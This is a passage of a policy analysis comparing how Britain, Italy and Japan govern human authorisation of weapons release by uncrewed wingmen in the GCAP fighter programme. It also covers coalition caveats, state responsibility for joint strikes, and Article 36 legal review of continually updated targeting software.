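Italy has explained its position mainly at the UN talks in Geneva, where it supports a two-tier approach. The first tier would ban autonomous weapons that no force could use in line with humanitarian law. The second would regulate weapons that select and attack targets with some autonomy but stay under human control. France and Germany support the same structure.

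The patrol order belongs in the second tier if its limits count as human control. They probably do for Italy, whose delegate read the agreed UN text as recognising indirect control. Italy could still add its own conditions, such as a shorter time limit or a ban on such orders near airways.

Italy's national law adds little on who authorises weapons release. Parliament passed a general law on AI in September 2025, but it excludes the armed forces' defence activities, much as the EU's AI Act does. Those activities must still respect the rights and freedoms in the constitution. The constitution also rejects war as a means of aggression, which limits Italy's reasons for fighting but not how a pilot and an uncrewed wingman divide the tasks in an attack.

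Italy is the only EU member among the three partners, so the European Defence Fund's ban on paying for certain weapons matters most to Italian companies. The ban would apply to a wingman that one of them developed with a grant from the fund, but not to GCAP, which the governments pay for from national budgets.

Leonardo, the main Italian company in GCAP, formed a joint venture in 2025 with the Turkish manufacturer Baykar, so Italian fighters might eventually lead a version of Baykar's Kızılelma. If Italy bought the aircraft, it would have to decide whether to accept, remove or restrict the autonomous patrols that Baykar plans, possibly before a treaty settles the question.

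### Japan

Japan has made the firmest promise of the three. In a 2024 working paper for the United Nations, it said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. It does plan to use AI and uncrewed systems with human involvement, partly to reduce human error and save personnel. The Self-Defense Forces have struggled for years to recruit enough people, so saving personnel matters more to Japan than to many other countries.

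The promise depends heavily on what "involvement" means. An officer who signs the patrol order at 14:00 is involved in an attack at 14:20, at least in the ordinary sense. The paper doesn't require that officer, or anyone else, to look at the aircraft before the missile is launched.

In June 2025 the defence ministry turned the promise into a procedure, with a guideline on AI in the research and development of defence equipment. The review has three steps:

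1. Officials sort the equipment into high and low risk, mainly according to how far the AI's output affects the use of destructive force.
2. High-risk equipment goes through a legal and policy review. It must be possible to use the equipment lawfully, and it must not be a fully autonomous lethal weapon without human involvement.
3. A technical review then examines, among other things, whether responsibility is clear, whether operators can understand and control the system, and how reliable it is.

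Software that selects targets for wingman B would almost certainly be high risk, while software that predicts when its engine needs servicing would not.

Japan's procedure is stricter on paper than Britain's. Its second step can stop a project because of the kind of weapon it is, whereas Britain's directive requires officials to manage the risks of whatever the ministry decides to build. But the Japanese guideline covers research and development, not orders in combat, and it is unclear how reviewers would treat a function that Britain or Italy had developed for the shared fighter.

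Japan also has unusual limits on the use of force. Article 9 of its constitution renounces war. Under the government's interpretation since 2014, Japan may use force only if an attack on it, or on a country close to it, threatens Japan's survival, and no other suitable means exist. Even then, it may use only the minimum force necessary. These conditions mainly govern the national decision to fight, and don't determine whether a pilot must approve each shot once that decision is lawful.

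Japan's peacetime rules are more relevant to an uncrewed wingman. Article 95 of the Self-Defense Forces Act lets service members use weapons to protect aircraft and other equipment they are guarding, but they may not harm people except in self-defence or out of necessity. A Japanese commander could therefore justify shooting down an uncrewed attacker to save a wingman much more easily than shooting down a crewed one. Because the article gives this power to service members, software would have to act on a person's decision.

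The government draws a similar line between crewed and uncrewed intruders. In February 2023, after suspected Chinese balloons had crossed Japanese airspace, it relaxed its rules so that forces could fire at uncrewed aircraft to protect people on the ground or other air traffic. It kept the requirement of self-defence or necessity for crewed intruders. A Japanese wingman on a peacetime patrol would have to distinguish crewed from uncrewed targets, and sensors can't always do this. For example, a fighter converted into a target drone looks much like one with a pilot.

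Japan plans to build its own wingmen. In December 2023 it agreed with the United States to research AI for uncrewed aircraft, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries showed wingman concepts in 2024. If software from that research follows the Pentagon's categories, Japan's reviewers will have to decide whether an operator who selects only a group of aircraft is involved enough.

### The three positions compared

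| | Britain | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main public texts | 2022 statement, 2024 directive | Statements at the UN talks | 2024 working paper, 2025 guideline |
| Per-target approval | Acceptable, but not required | Acceptable, but not required | Acceptable, but not explicitly required |
| Advance approval | Acceptable if the limits suit the context | Apparently acceptable as indirect control | Unclear, depends on what counts as involvement |
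| Automatic fire at incoming missiles | Accepted on warships | Accepted on warships | Accepted on warships |
| Automatic return fire at a crewed aircraft | No specific public rule | No specific public rule | Very hard to justify in peacetime to save a wingman, unclear in war |

The partners could probably agree quickly to have a pilot approve each crewed target and to let interceptors fire automatically at missiles. Advance approval for attacks on crewed aircraft would be much harder to agree on. Neither Britain nor Japan has published how it would judge such a case, so Britain might accept the patrol order while Japan's reviewers rejected it, or both might accept it.

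The countries' positions in UN talks are a poor guide to their domestic rules. In 2023 Japan and Britain joined the United States and several others in proposing draft articles for autonomous weapons based on existing humanitarian law, and in September 2026 both supported American wording on human control. Italy usually sides with France and Germany, which want somewhat stricter rules. Yet only Japan has a procedure that can stop a project, even though Italy seems stricter in the talks.

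### What the GCAP documents disclose

The public GCAP documents cover money and organisation in detail. The three governments' December 2023 treaty sets up the agency that manages the programme and a steering committee to direct it. The UK Ministry of Defence puts Britain's spending on the programme at £8.6 billion over four years. It lists AI among the programme's technologies and calls the aircraft a "sixth-generation stealth fighter". Under the ministry's plan, Britain's own wingman programme will draw on technology and expertise that the GCAP partners are developing.

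These documents don't specify whether the pilot has to approve each target, whether the fighter can give a wingman an order that covers a class of targets, or who takes over if the link fails. The partners may well have discussed these questions in secret. They may also have left them for later, since they are still setting the aircraft's key requirements.

The three countries may not share the same wingmen, because Britain and Japan each plan their own and Italy may turn to Baykar. They would then share the fighter, its AI assistant and the messages it uses to command other aircraft. A decision about authority could therefore be made in the technical specification for those messages. A pilot couldn't send a patrol order using an approval message with space only for one track number and an expiry time, but adding fields for a zone, a target class and a number of shots would let a pilot from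 any of the three countries send one, unless something else prevented it.

### One aircraft for three policies

The partners could build the aircraft to the strictest national rule. If they left out advance approval, they would have less to test, and each government could tell its parliament that the aircraft lacked the function. But Britain would lose the option that Carns wants to keep, and jamming could stop British wingmen from firing.

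It is also hard to say which rule is strictest. Japan's peacetime law is strict about harming people to protect equipment, but Italy or Britain might set tighter limits near airways. If the partners applied the most cautious rule to every target, a pilot would also have to approve each interceptor, with hardly any time to decide. A common strict rule therefore makes more sense for crewed targets than for missiles.

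The partners could instead use national software settings. Air forces already adapt shared aircraft in a similar way. All three countries fly the American F-35, which relies on mission data files to recognise radars and other threats. Two aircraft of the same model can carry different files, and Britain has prepared its files with Australia at a laboratory in Florida.

Settings for weapons authority would need more careful testing. Three on/off switches, for advance approval, automatic interceptors and automatic return fire, allow eight combinations, and six allow 64. Each country might use only one or two, but testers would also have to show that a disabled function stays off after a restart, a fault or an update, because a failed switch could give the wingman authority its government never granted.

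People can also load the wrong settings. Suppose the three fleets fly 60,000 sorties a year and ground crews load the wrong file once in every 10,000 sorties. Six sorties a year would begin with the wrong rules. To prevent this, each country could sign its files with a secret key, and each aircraft could reject any file without its own country's signature. An aircraft with no valid file would require the pilot to approve every target.

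Japan might not accept a function that engineers had only switched off, because a wingman with a locked patrol mode might still count as an autonomous weapon under the UN experts' capability test. Leaving out the necessary code would avoid this, but if Japan insisted on it, the partners would have to maintain two versions of the weapons software, and a fix for one might not work in the other.

The cheapest solution is to build every function into every aircraft and rely on rules of engagement to control which ones are used. Britain did roughly this with the Brimstone missile, keeping its radar mode through the war in Afghanistan and later using it in Libya. A government can change its rules of engagement within hours, while new software may take months.

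But this solution relies on people to follow the rules, sometimes under fire and short of sleep. A pilot who selects the wrong menu might activate a patrol order that the government has forbidden, and the aircraft would carry it out. The solution may also fail Japan's review, which examines the equipment and not the orders its users will receive.

Supporters of rules of engagement have a strong objection to a software lock. A lock that looks sensible in peacetime could stop a squadron from using its wingmen's missiles when an enemy jams every link, and crewed aircraft might be lost as a result. A national command could unlock the function by sending a signed file, but probably not during a battle, so the commander would have to ask for it beforehand. That delay has some value because it forces someone to decide deliberately and leaves a record of who did.

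A mixture of the three solutions is probably best. The shared software could require a human to approve each crewed target, and it could set an expiry time for every approval and record who gave it. It could also fire interceptors at missiles automatically, which none of the three countries seems to oppose in principle. Advance approval could be a separate module that Britain or Italy could install and Japan could leave out. Each country's rules of engagement could then restrict, but not extend, what its software allows.

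The partners would still have to share some of the cost of keeping that module separate, even if only Britain wanted it. They would also need to agree on it while setting the key requirements, because reserving a place for a module is much easier than separating one function from finished weapons software.

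## Different national rules inside one coalition network

Even if Britain, Italy and Japan agree on the software for their fighter, its pilots will often fly with allies who had no part in that agreement. Coalitions have handled differing national rules for decades, mostly by giving each state an officer at headquarters who can object to a mission. A combat cloud that passes targets between states within seconds could leave that officer very little time to object.

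### How a coalition divides authority today

In a NATO air operation, the allies agree on common rules of engagement. Each state then normally gives the operation's commander only "operational control" of its aircraft, which lets the commander use them for agreed tasks within limits of time and place. An air operations centre plans the missions and issues an air tasking order, a flying plan for the next 24 hours.

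States can add national caveats, which limit what their own forces may do within the coalition. *NATO at War* (Auerswald and Saideman, 2014) describes caveats on where a unit may go, whether it may fight at night and whether it may take part in offensive operations. For situations that its caveats don't cover, each state names an officer, known in NATO as the red card holder, who can refuse a mission on its behalf. In June 1999 the British general Mike Jackson used this power to refuse an order from NATO's American supreme commander to block the runways at Pristina airport against Russian reinforcements.

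In air operations, the red card holder often works with a team that includes a lawyer. According to a summary of research on these teams by Utrecht University, they ask whether their state is allowed to strike a target, whether it wants to, and whether it can with the weapons available. A red card stops only that state's own aircraft. The commander can give the target to another state, so it may still be struck after a veto.

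### Afghanistan and Libya

Saideman and Auerswald report in *Comparing Caveats* that NATO commanders in Afghanistan worked with between 50 and 80 known national restrictions, or caveats. There were also an unknown number of unwritten caveats, which more than one senior commander called "insidious". In 2006 a Norwegian team came under attack in the northern city of Meymana. Caveats kept nearby NATO forces, most of them German, from leaving their own areas to help, and the British eventually sent a relief force.

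Auerswald and Saideman, in *NATO in Afghanistan*, drew on more than 250 interviews to explain why the rules differed. They argue that coalition governments, such as those in Germany and the Netherlands, tend to impose more caveats than presidents or single-party governments, because each party can demand conditions before it agrees to send troops. If they are right, allies that buy the same aircraft will fly it under different rules, and those rules may change after an election.

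Twelve of NATO's 28 members sent aircraft for the 2011 air campaign in Libya, as did Sweden, Jordan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to *Reflections on Operation Unified Protector* (Phinney, 2014). Phinney, a deputy director of the air command, recalls that its intelligence chief brought the red card holders into target planning early, so the state assigned to attack a target had normally settled any objections before the commander approved it. Targets that appeared during a mission left less time, so the red card holders took part in the decision in the operations room.

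According to an official inquiry for the Norwegian government, Norway's red card holder checked the law, the UN mandate, the intelligence and the choice of weapon, and could hold back or abort a mission. When in doubt, the officer called headquarters in Norway, where in practice a single general answered urgent questions. The inquiry heard that relying on one general was a weak point. Norway had declared no caveats, yet it had instructed its officers not to help with attacks aimed directly at Muammar Gaddafi and the political leadership. It gave most such limits orally.

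The Norwegians also caught a mistake in the target file for one of their missions. The file described an electrical tower, but their intelligence staff noticed that the pictures seemed to show religious buildings. After the Norwegians raised the matter, the headquarters concluded that the target was a mosque and removed it from the list. The correction protected the building from every state's aircraft, because all of them relied on the same information.

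Allied officials are now pressing to reduce national limits, known as caveats. Euronews (2025) reports that in October 2025 the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, said caveats on fighter jets made it harder for the alliance's supreme commander to respond immediately. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, wanted "one set of rules".

In a fast campaign, a national team might have little time to review each target. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) cites reports of nearly 900 American and Israeli strikes on Iran in the first 12 hours of the attack that began on 28 February, or about one every 48 seconds. If a team needed ten minutes per target, keeping up would take 12 or 13 teams working without a break. But planners had prepared many of those targets from years of data, and a state can review a prepared target days ahead. The pace is a much bigger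 problem for targets that appear during the operation, which a combat cloud should help to find.

### One attack by four states

Suppose a surveillance drone from one state finds a truck-mounted missile launcher. A second state operates the software that classifies it. A pilot from a third state approves the attack, and a fourth state's uncrewed wingman fires. The coalition's rules of engagement apply throughout, and each state's own rules also apply to its part of the operation.

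| Contribution | National rules that apply | Who needs to know of a caveat | What the state may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Limits on sharing data for attacks | Whoever distributes the track | Knowingly supplying data for an unlawful attack |
| Classification software | Limits on where and for what others may use it | The pilot and the coalition's planners | Concealing a fault that it knew about |
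| Pilot | Rules on identifying and approving targets | The wingman's state and the planners | Approving an attack without feasible checks |
| Wingman | Limits on the use of its weapons | The pilot, before choosing a wingman | Letting the weapon fire when its own staff should have stopped it |

Versions of this problem have already occurred with crewed aircraft. In March 2017, coalition aircraft bombed a school building near Raqqa, Syria, that was reportedly sheltering displaced families. German media reported that German Tornados had photographed the building shortly before. A state that contributes only pictures can therefore play a part in a disputed attack.

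At Kunduz in Afghanistan in September 2009, a German colonel ordered American jets to bomb two hijacked fuel tankers. The crews had offered to fly low over the crowd around the tankers as a warning, but he refused. Auerswald and Saideman put the civilian deaths at more than a hundred, though other counts are lower. Germany faced most of the criticism, even though the Americans had released the bombs.

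The American crews could at least question the order. Auerswald and Saideman note that pilots usually hold red card authority themselves, because the situation on the ground may change after headquarters has approved a target. British crews over Libya abandoned attacks when civilians were in the area. Phinney describes another case in which someone in an aircraft steered a laser-guided bomb away as a civilian approached the target.

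An uncrewed wingman has nobody on board to make this last check. To keep that check, the fourth state must keep one of its own officers connected to the wingman, write its limits into the software, or trust the foreign pilot to apply them. Trusting the pilot is quickest, but it only works if the pilot knows the limits.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts accept many of them as customary law. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own armed forces. If the pilot in the example approves the attack without checking whether people are in the warehouse, the pilot's state is responsible for that failure. The wingman's state is also responsible if its officer saw people there and could have stopped the shot but didn't.

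Under Article 16, a state that assists another is responsible if it knows the circumstances that make the act unlawful, and if the act would also be unlawful if the assisting state committed it itself. The Commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must intend its help to make the unlawful act easier, which some lawyers consider too demanding. A state that passes on the launcher's position in good faith would not be responsible under this article for a reckless attack by its ally. If it learned that the same ally had already hit several inhabited buildings using its data, and changed nothing, its defence would be much weaker. All states must also "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions, which the International Committee of the Red Cross reads as a duty to try to prevent likely violations by partners.

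Several states can be responsible for the same wrong, and each must then answer for its own conduct, so a dispute over whose fault it was doesn't by itself free any of them. But someone has to prove what each state did. *Unintentional Air Strikes during Dynamic Operations*, from NATO's air-power centre (JAPCC), lists two attacks on Syrian hospitals in 2016 with no clear evidence of which nation or coalition was at fault.

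A combat cloud could make it easier to trace responsibility for an attack by recording which sensor, software version and person contributed to it. The states would have to agree beforehand to keep those records and show them to investigators. Otherwise each state could classify its own part of the record, and victims might find it harder to establish who was responsible than after an attack by a single crewed jet.

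Foreign data can also leave the attacking state unable to check its own decision. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosives inside caused a far larger blast that killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch had relied heavily on American information about the target. The Dutch red card holder could veto the strike, but the veto was of limited use because the holder couldn't see the evidence behind that information.

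### Putting national rules into the network

One option is to tag data and weapons with national permissions. The drone's country could label the launcher's track for use in surveillance but not in an attack, and the wingman's country could label its missiles for use only outside towns. Software would then offer the pilot only permitted combinations of data and weapons.

Labels go out of date. If a government withdraws permission to attack in a district at noon, but the wingman updates its permissions every 15 minutes, it could still fire there until 12:15, or for longer if an enemy jams the link and the old permission has no expiry time. According to Phinney, a similar problem arose during the Libya campaign, when the operations centre in Italy postponed a strike but staff in Türkiye missed the change and reported the target as hit. NATO then published the information, which gave the target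 away. Those offices belonged to the same command, whereas a combat cloud would have to keep many national systems up to date.

A label is also only as reliable as the description of the target. In the mosque case, a rule against attacking religious buildings would not have blocked the mission, because the file described an electrical tower.

More ambitiously, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning rules of engagement and the commander's intent into legal clauses that a computer can execute. Certain kinds of attack would be possible only if a separate legal check for each designated officer permitted them. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, but a coalition could adapt the idea by letting each state run its own check and share only a yes or no.

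Programmers would first need to know what the rules mean, which allies can dispute even in agreed doctrine. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, records Belgium's objection to a diagram of when different rules apply, because Belgium insists that the law of armed conflict still applies in self-defence. *Conceptualizing caveats for political research* (2018) reports that researchers also disagree about what counts as a caveat. A common data format would therefore need its own definition.

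Other rules require judgement. During the Libyan campaign, officers watched live pictures of a vehicle firing missiles into residential areas of Misrata. It was next to what looked like a warehouse, and they saw no civilians nearby. But the coalition's restrictions protected civilian buildings, and its method of estimating damage often didn't distinguish warehouses from other kinds of building, so the rule also protected the vehicle. A computer would apply such a rule faster, but a person could ask the commander for an exception. Norway's instruction about Gaddafi would be harder still for software to apply, since a command bunker might be both a military headquarters and his hiding place.

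The wingman could also store its owner's rules and reject orders that break them. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) suggested something similar, with a switch that prevents an attack if the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid it. A state could then enforce its limits even if the pilot didn't know them. But if the wingman rejects the order only after it has flown into position, the launcher may have driven away. It would be better for the pilot's software to check beforehand which wingmen could take the shot.

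Those questions could reveal a secret caveat. Suppose a state forbids its wingmen to attack within a certain distance of a city, and allies know only that the distance is between 0 and 32 km. An ally could halve that range by asking about a target 16 km from the city, and five well-chosen questions would narrow the limit to within 1 km. The state could give vague or delayed answers, but this would make its wingmen less useful. Allies usually need to know the limit anyway to plan around it. For this reason, NATO's Parliamentary Assembly called in 2005 for an end to undeclared caveats, according to Mello's *National restrictions in multinational military operations*.

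Requiring every state's consent also reduces the number of attacks that can go ahead. If each of four states permits 90% of proposed attacks and their objections are independent, about 66% go ahead. More would go ahead if the states tended to object to the same attacks. However, a state whose system failed to respond could block every attack. Treating silence as consent would prevent this, but it would defeat the purpose of the veto.

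Hart (2025), in *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, argues that NATO should delegate authority in advance and use AI to reach hundreds of strikes a day. Hart is a retired British air vice-marshal who works for Oracle, which has a commercial interest in such systems. His point about delay is still good, because a general who has to answer every urgent call can't keep up with hundreds of targets. But if a state gives its permission in advance, its red card holder can't catch a mistake like the mosque unless someone still examines the individual target.

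The simplest option is to restrict each wingman to a team from its own state. The pilot then knows the wingman's caveats, and it is clearer who is responsible for the weapon. But a small air force may not have a suitable crewed jet nearby, and its wingmen couldn't join an allied pilot if their own leader were shot down. The restriction would also rule out a kind of cooperation that worked well in Libya, where American Predator drones regularly marked targets with lasers for foreign jets. A national team may still attack using another state's track, so the risk of a wrong classification remains.

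A coalition could reasonably combine these methods. Software on the wingman is well suited to enforcing fixed limits, such as a border or a type of weapon, while a national officer should decide questions that need judgement. If a state can't tell its allies about an important caveat, it should probably keep its wingmen in national teams.

### When only one partner allows advance approval

Suppose two partners each send a fighter and an armed wingman on the same patrol. The strict partner requires a human to approve every target, while the permissive partner accepts the half-hour patrol order described earlier.

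| Pilot's state | Wingman's state | A workable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | The pilot approves each target |
| Strict | Permissive | The pilot approves each target, and the wingman's patrol order stays off while this pilot leads it |
| Permissive | Strict | The wingman rejects patrol orders and accepts approvals for single targets, if its state trusts a foreign pilot to give them |
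| Permissive | Permissive | The wingman may follow the patrol order, but the strict partner has to decide whether to supply it with tracks |

In the last and most awkward case, eight enemy aircraft arrive together, and the strict partner's pilot has time to approve attacks on only three under the earlier time budget. The permissive partner's wingman could fire at others without waiting, perhaps using tracks from the strict partner's radar. The strict partner would have kept its promise about its own weapons, but the coalition would still be letting a machine choose crewed targets. Planners might send the permissive partner's wingmen wherever they expected the least time for approval.

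Governments have accepted similar divisions before. During the Kosovo war in 1999, Norway ruled out ground attacks by its F-16s while its allies bombed Serbian targets, according to Mello. Under Article 16, the strict partner could be responsible for helping the permissive one only if the attack itself broke international law, not merely the strict partner's national policy.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions offers a possible model. States that have joined it may fight alongside states that still use these weapons, but may not expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is exclusively their own. Similarly, the strict partner could let its pilots fly with the permissive partner's wingmen but forbid them to activate a patrol order or ask an ally to do so. It would still need a separate rule on sharing tracks, since data from its radar may be used across the network to support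 an order it would never give.

The two systems could also produce different decisions about the same aircraft. Suppose the strict partner's pilot refuses to attack an enemy jet that seems to be surrendering, but the permissive partner's wingman fails to detect the signal and is allowed to fire under the patrol order. If the network records only "refused", without the reason, it could treat the pilot's decision as a national caveat and offer the target to the wingman.

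The network should therefore distinguish a national caveat from a warning that something is wrong with the target. A caveat would make it look for another state's weapon, while a warning would suspend every wingman's permission to attack that aircraft until a person had checked it. A government might disguise a secret caveat as a warning, and false warnings could let real enemies escape. The person who clears the warning would need the evidence behind it, as the headquarters staff did when the Norwegians questioned the electrical tower.

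## Legal review of weapons software that keeps changing

Each state in a coalition network must also establish that it may lawfully use its own aircraft and software. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires this check, which lawyers usually call a weapons review, for every new weapon. The rule dates from 1977, when a missile might stay much the same for years after it entered service, whereas the software in an uncrewed wingman could change every week.

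### What Article 36 requires

The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". It has to apply every rule that binds it, so two allies that have joined different treaties may reach different conclusions about the same missile.

*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that a state only has to consider a weapon's normal or expected use, since people can misuse almost anything. A state that buys a weapon must review it itself and can't rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another state. Germany would therefore have to review the Valkyrie if it bought the aircraft, and Britain, Italy and Japan each have to review their shared fighter's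 weapons.

The Protocol has more than 170 parties, including those three countries as well as France and Germany. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) names the United States and Israel as the only non-parties known to review their weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law. The ICRC argues that every state needs to review its weapons, whether or not it has joined the Protocol, because all states must ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. Buchan agrees, but thinks this general duty is narrower than Article 36 and applies only before a weapon enters service.

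Far fewer states seem to review weapons than have promised to. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, which Buchan cites, put the known number at fewer than 20 in 2019. When Lawand wrote the ICRC's guide, only six states had given the organisation their procedures: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. Britain and France said they had procedures but didn't share them, although Britain published a description in 2016. Sanders and Copeland's *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) found no standard method for reviewing these weapons.

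### Reviewing an ordinary missile

Suppose Britain wants to buy an air-to-air missile whose warhead bursts into metal fragments. Legal reviewers first collect a technical description, a list of intended targets, and test results on accuracy, reliability and the area the warhead covers. They then check whether any treaty or customary rule bans this kind of weapon. One treaty, for example, bans weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays can't detect, but it doesn't ban this missile because metal shows up on X-rays.

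The reviewers next apply the rules that cover all weapons. They ask whether a crew can aim the missile at a specific target and limit its effects, and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering or severe and lasting damage to the environment. A missile that reliably follows the aircraft the pilot selected should pass, but it would fail if it often switched to the nearest airliner.

Lawand also asks reviewers to consider the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience", both from the Protocol's Martens clause. Buchan thinks the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules. If he is wrong, the clause could become a separate obstacle for weapons that choose people as targets.

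The reviewers can approve the missile, reject it, demand a design change or attach conditions. They might forbid crews from firing it near an airway unless the launching aircraft can keep sending it updates. Commanders would then have to include that condition in the rules of engagement.

This review normally leaves commanders and crews to judge whether a target has been correctly identified and whether an attack will be proportionate, as Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). That makes sense for a missile fired at a target a pilot has chosen. But under the half-hour patrol order, wingman B's software identifies the target and applies the safety margin around airliners, so a lawyer has to know how well it does both.

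Copeland proposes a "functional review" for weapons software that keeps changing. Reviewers would list the targeting rules that apply to each function, then test the function in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics. They would also determine how much human control the function needs to stay lawful. They might, for example, approve wingman B to select targets over closed sea but not beside an airway. The Australian Defence Force planned to trial functional reviews for 12 to 24 months from March 2024.

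### Whether the AI assistant needs a review

The AI assistant in the Eurofighter carries no weapons, and the Protocol doesn't define "means of warfare". Justin McClelland, who reviewed weapons for the British forces, included equipment that isn't a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Boulanin and Verbruggen, in a study of Article 36 for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, would include a surveillance system if it collects and processes information for targeting. Buchan, citing Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders (2023) in support, concludes that navigation software needs no review, while software that identifies targets does, even if humans make the final decision.

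Klonowska (2022), a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, suggests asking four questions about a piece of equipment:

- Could it lead the state to break international law?
- Is it an integral part of important military decisions, such as targeting?
- Does it interpret or filter information before a human sees it?
- Does the state intend to use it in combat?

The AI assistant meets all four criteria, because it interprets sensor data and recommends shots. Fusion software meets them too.

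American lawyers might disagree about whether the assistant needs legal review, because the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general. They would have to decide whether the assistant is an integral part of a weapon system. Buchan regards Israel's Iron Dome as a single system because it runs without interruption from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. In the Eurofighter example, the controller and the pilot interrupt the sequence, so a lawyer could argue that the assistant is separate from the missile.

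That argument looks weak if both people rely on the assistant's track. A lawyer who reviewed only the missile would learn that it usually hits the aircraft it is sent after, but not how often the assistant sends it after the wrong one. The best objection to including the assistant is that much of the combat cloud might then need a review, including the clocks that time-stamp its messages. Klonowska's questions exclude many of these parts, and reviewers could examine the rest together as inputs to identification.

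### Which updates count as a new weapon

The published rules set different thresholds for a fresh review. Lawand's guide covers existing weapons whose function changes and approved weapons that are later modified. Britain's 2016 description requires another review after any change in a system's use or capability. Buchan would require one only after a "material" change. He says making a drone lighter to save fuel isn't material, but changing software that defends a state's own network so that it can attack an enemy's is.

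The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the military intends to modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. After later changes, testers must also check that the safety features still work. A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. These triggers are sensible, but officials still have to decide whether retraining a classifier makes its algorithm substantially different.

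Retraining is hard to classify for legal review because it can make the software less accurate without changing its function. The earlier classifier caught 95% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest. Suppose an update raises that 2% to 3%. If 10 of 100 aircraft are hostile, the share of flagged aircraft that aren't hostile rises from 16% to 22%. The software still identifies the same types of aircraft for the same purpose, so a rule that required review only when the function changed would not cover this update.

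One proposal is to require a new legal review whenever an update changes the function, target class or level of autonomy, and to treat changes in performance separately. The table applies that rule to the Eurofighter team.

| Update | What changes | Fresh legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller batteries in wingman A | Weight | No |
| A new enemy radar signal in the library | Identification performance | Only if performance leaves the approved range |
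| A retrained aircraft classifier | Identification performance | Only if performance leaves the approved range |
| Recognition of trucks as targets | Target class | Yes |
| Permission to use an ally's tracks for attacks | The evidence behind each shot | Yes, for identification |
| A patrol order in place of single approvals | Level of autonomy | Yes |

A change in the law can also require a new review of existing weapons. If the UN experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028 and Germany joins it, German lawyers would have to re-examine wingmen already in service. Britain and Norway try to avoid such surprises by considering likely changes in the law during the original review.

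### Updates in days

Saab, which makes the Gripen fighter, says it aims to change the aircraft's software in days or weeks. An air force at war would have good reason to want updates that fast. Saab has already flown an AI agent on the Gripen E.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two American military lawyers, describes an exercise at a May 2025 symposium. In the scenario, an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the attacker's sensors stop recognising the tanks. The attacker may need to update its software within hours, but the US Army sends reviews of substantially modified weapons to a central legal office. The lawyers argue that this office can't keep up. They suggest that it review the basic system once and let lawyers in the theatre of war review later modifications.

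A slow review can also endanger the people it is meant to protect. If wingman B's software confuses a friendly jet with an enemy one, the faulty version stays in use until the review of the correction is finished. In the meantime, the air force could switch off advance approval and have a pilot approve each target. That is better than skipping the review, although the pilot would still see the faulty identification.

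Local lawyers may not have the expertise to review these changes. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers could assess complex AI on the battlefield, since they may have no access to the engineers who built it. They could probably check whether an update stays within limits that specialists have already set, which is much easier than deciding what those limits should be.

Reviewing each aircraft separately would miss changes in its behaviour caused by other systems in the combat cloud. If an allied radar aircraft receives an update that makes it report distant tracks with more confidence, Wingman B may fire at aircraft it would have left alone a week earlier, even though its own software has not changed. With five systems in the network and three versions of each in service, there are 3⁵, or 243, possible combinations of software versions.

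An air force could not review all of those every week, but it could approve a list of versions that testers have tried together and have wingman B reject tracks from any other version when choosing targets. If an ally updated its radar aircraft without warning, wingman B could not use that aircraft's tracks to choose targets until testers had tried the new version with the others. This would be inconvenient, especially in a war, but it would give allies a strong reason to announce their updates.

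### An approved range of performance

Reviewers could approve a range of performance in advance and let updates pass without a new legal review if tests show that the updated software stays within that range. For wingman B, the software might have to flag at least 90% of enemy aircraft and wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of others, over sea and in stated weather. American medical regulators similarly approve plans for future changes to a device's software.

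A software update can lower the overall error rate while increasing the danger to some aircraft. Suppose the old software wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 friendly aircraft as hostile, including two of the ten with broken transponders. The new software flags only 15, but these include nine of the ten. The overall error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, but the rate for aircraft with broken transponders, such as a damaged jet returning to base, rises from 20% to 90%. The approved range therefore needs separate limits for damaged aircraft, airliners and other groups that the software might misidentify as hostile.

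Reviewers can't set such limits well if they don't see the software until it is finished. Article 36 already applies during study and development, and Copeland wants lawyers to explain the legal requirements to designers from the start. If a lawyer asks early for separate results on broken transponders, engineers might collect the necessary data, but the same request a month before delivery could delay the aircraft by a year.

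Klonowska is more sceptical about frequent changes. She told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that militaries usually can't test updated AI systems adequately and that a small change in code can have large consequences. In her thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), she argues that the promise of gradual improvement can hide a system's inherent shortcomings. The testing problem is a serious objection to an approved range, which only works if testers can tell whether an update is inside it.

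### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose testers present wingman B with n aircraft that it should not attack, and it attacks none of them. If its true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability at 5% gives the highest error rate that the tests leave plausible at 95% confidence:

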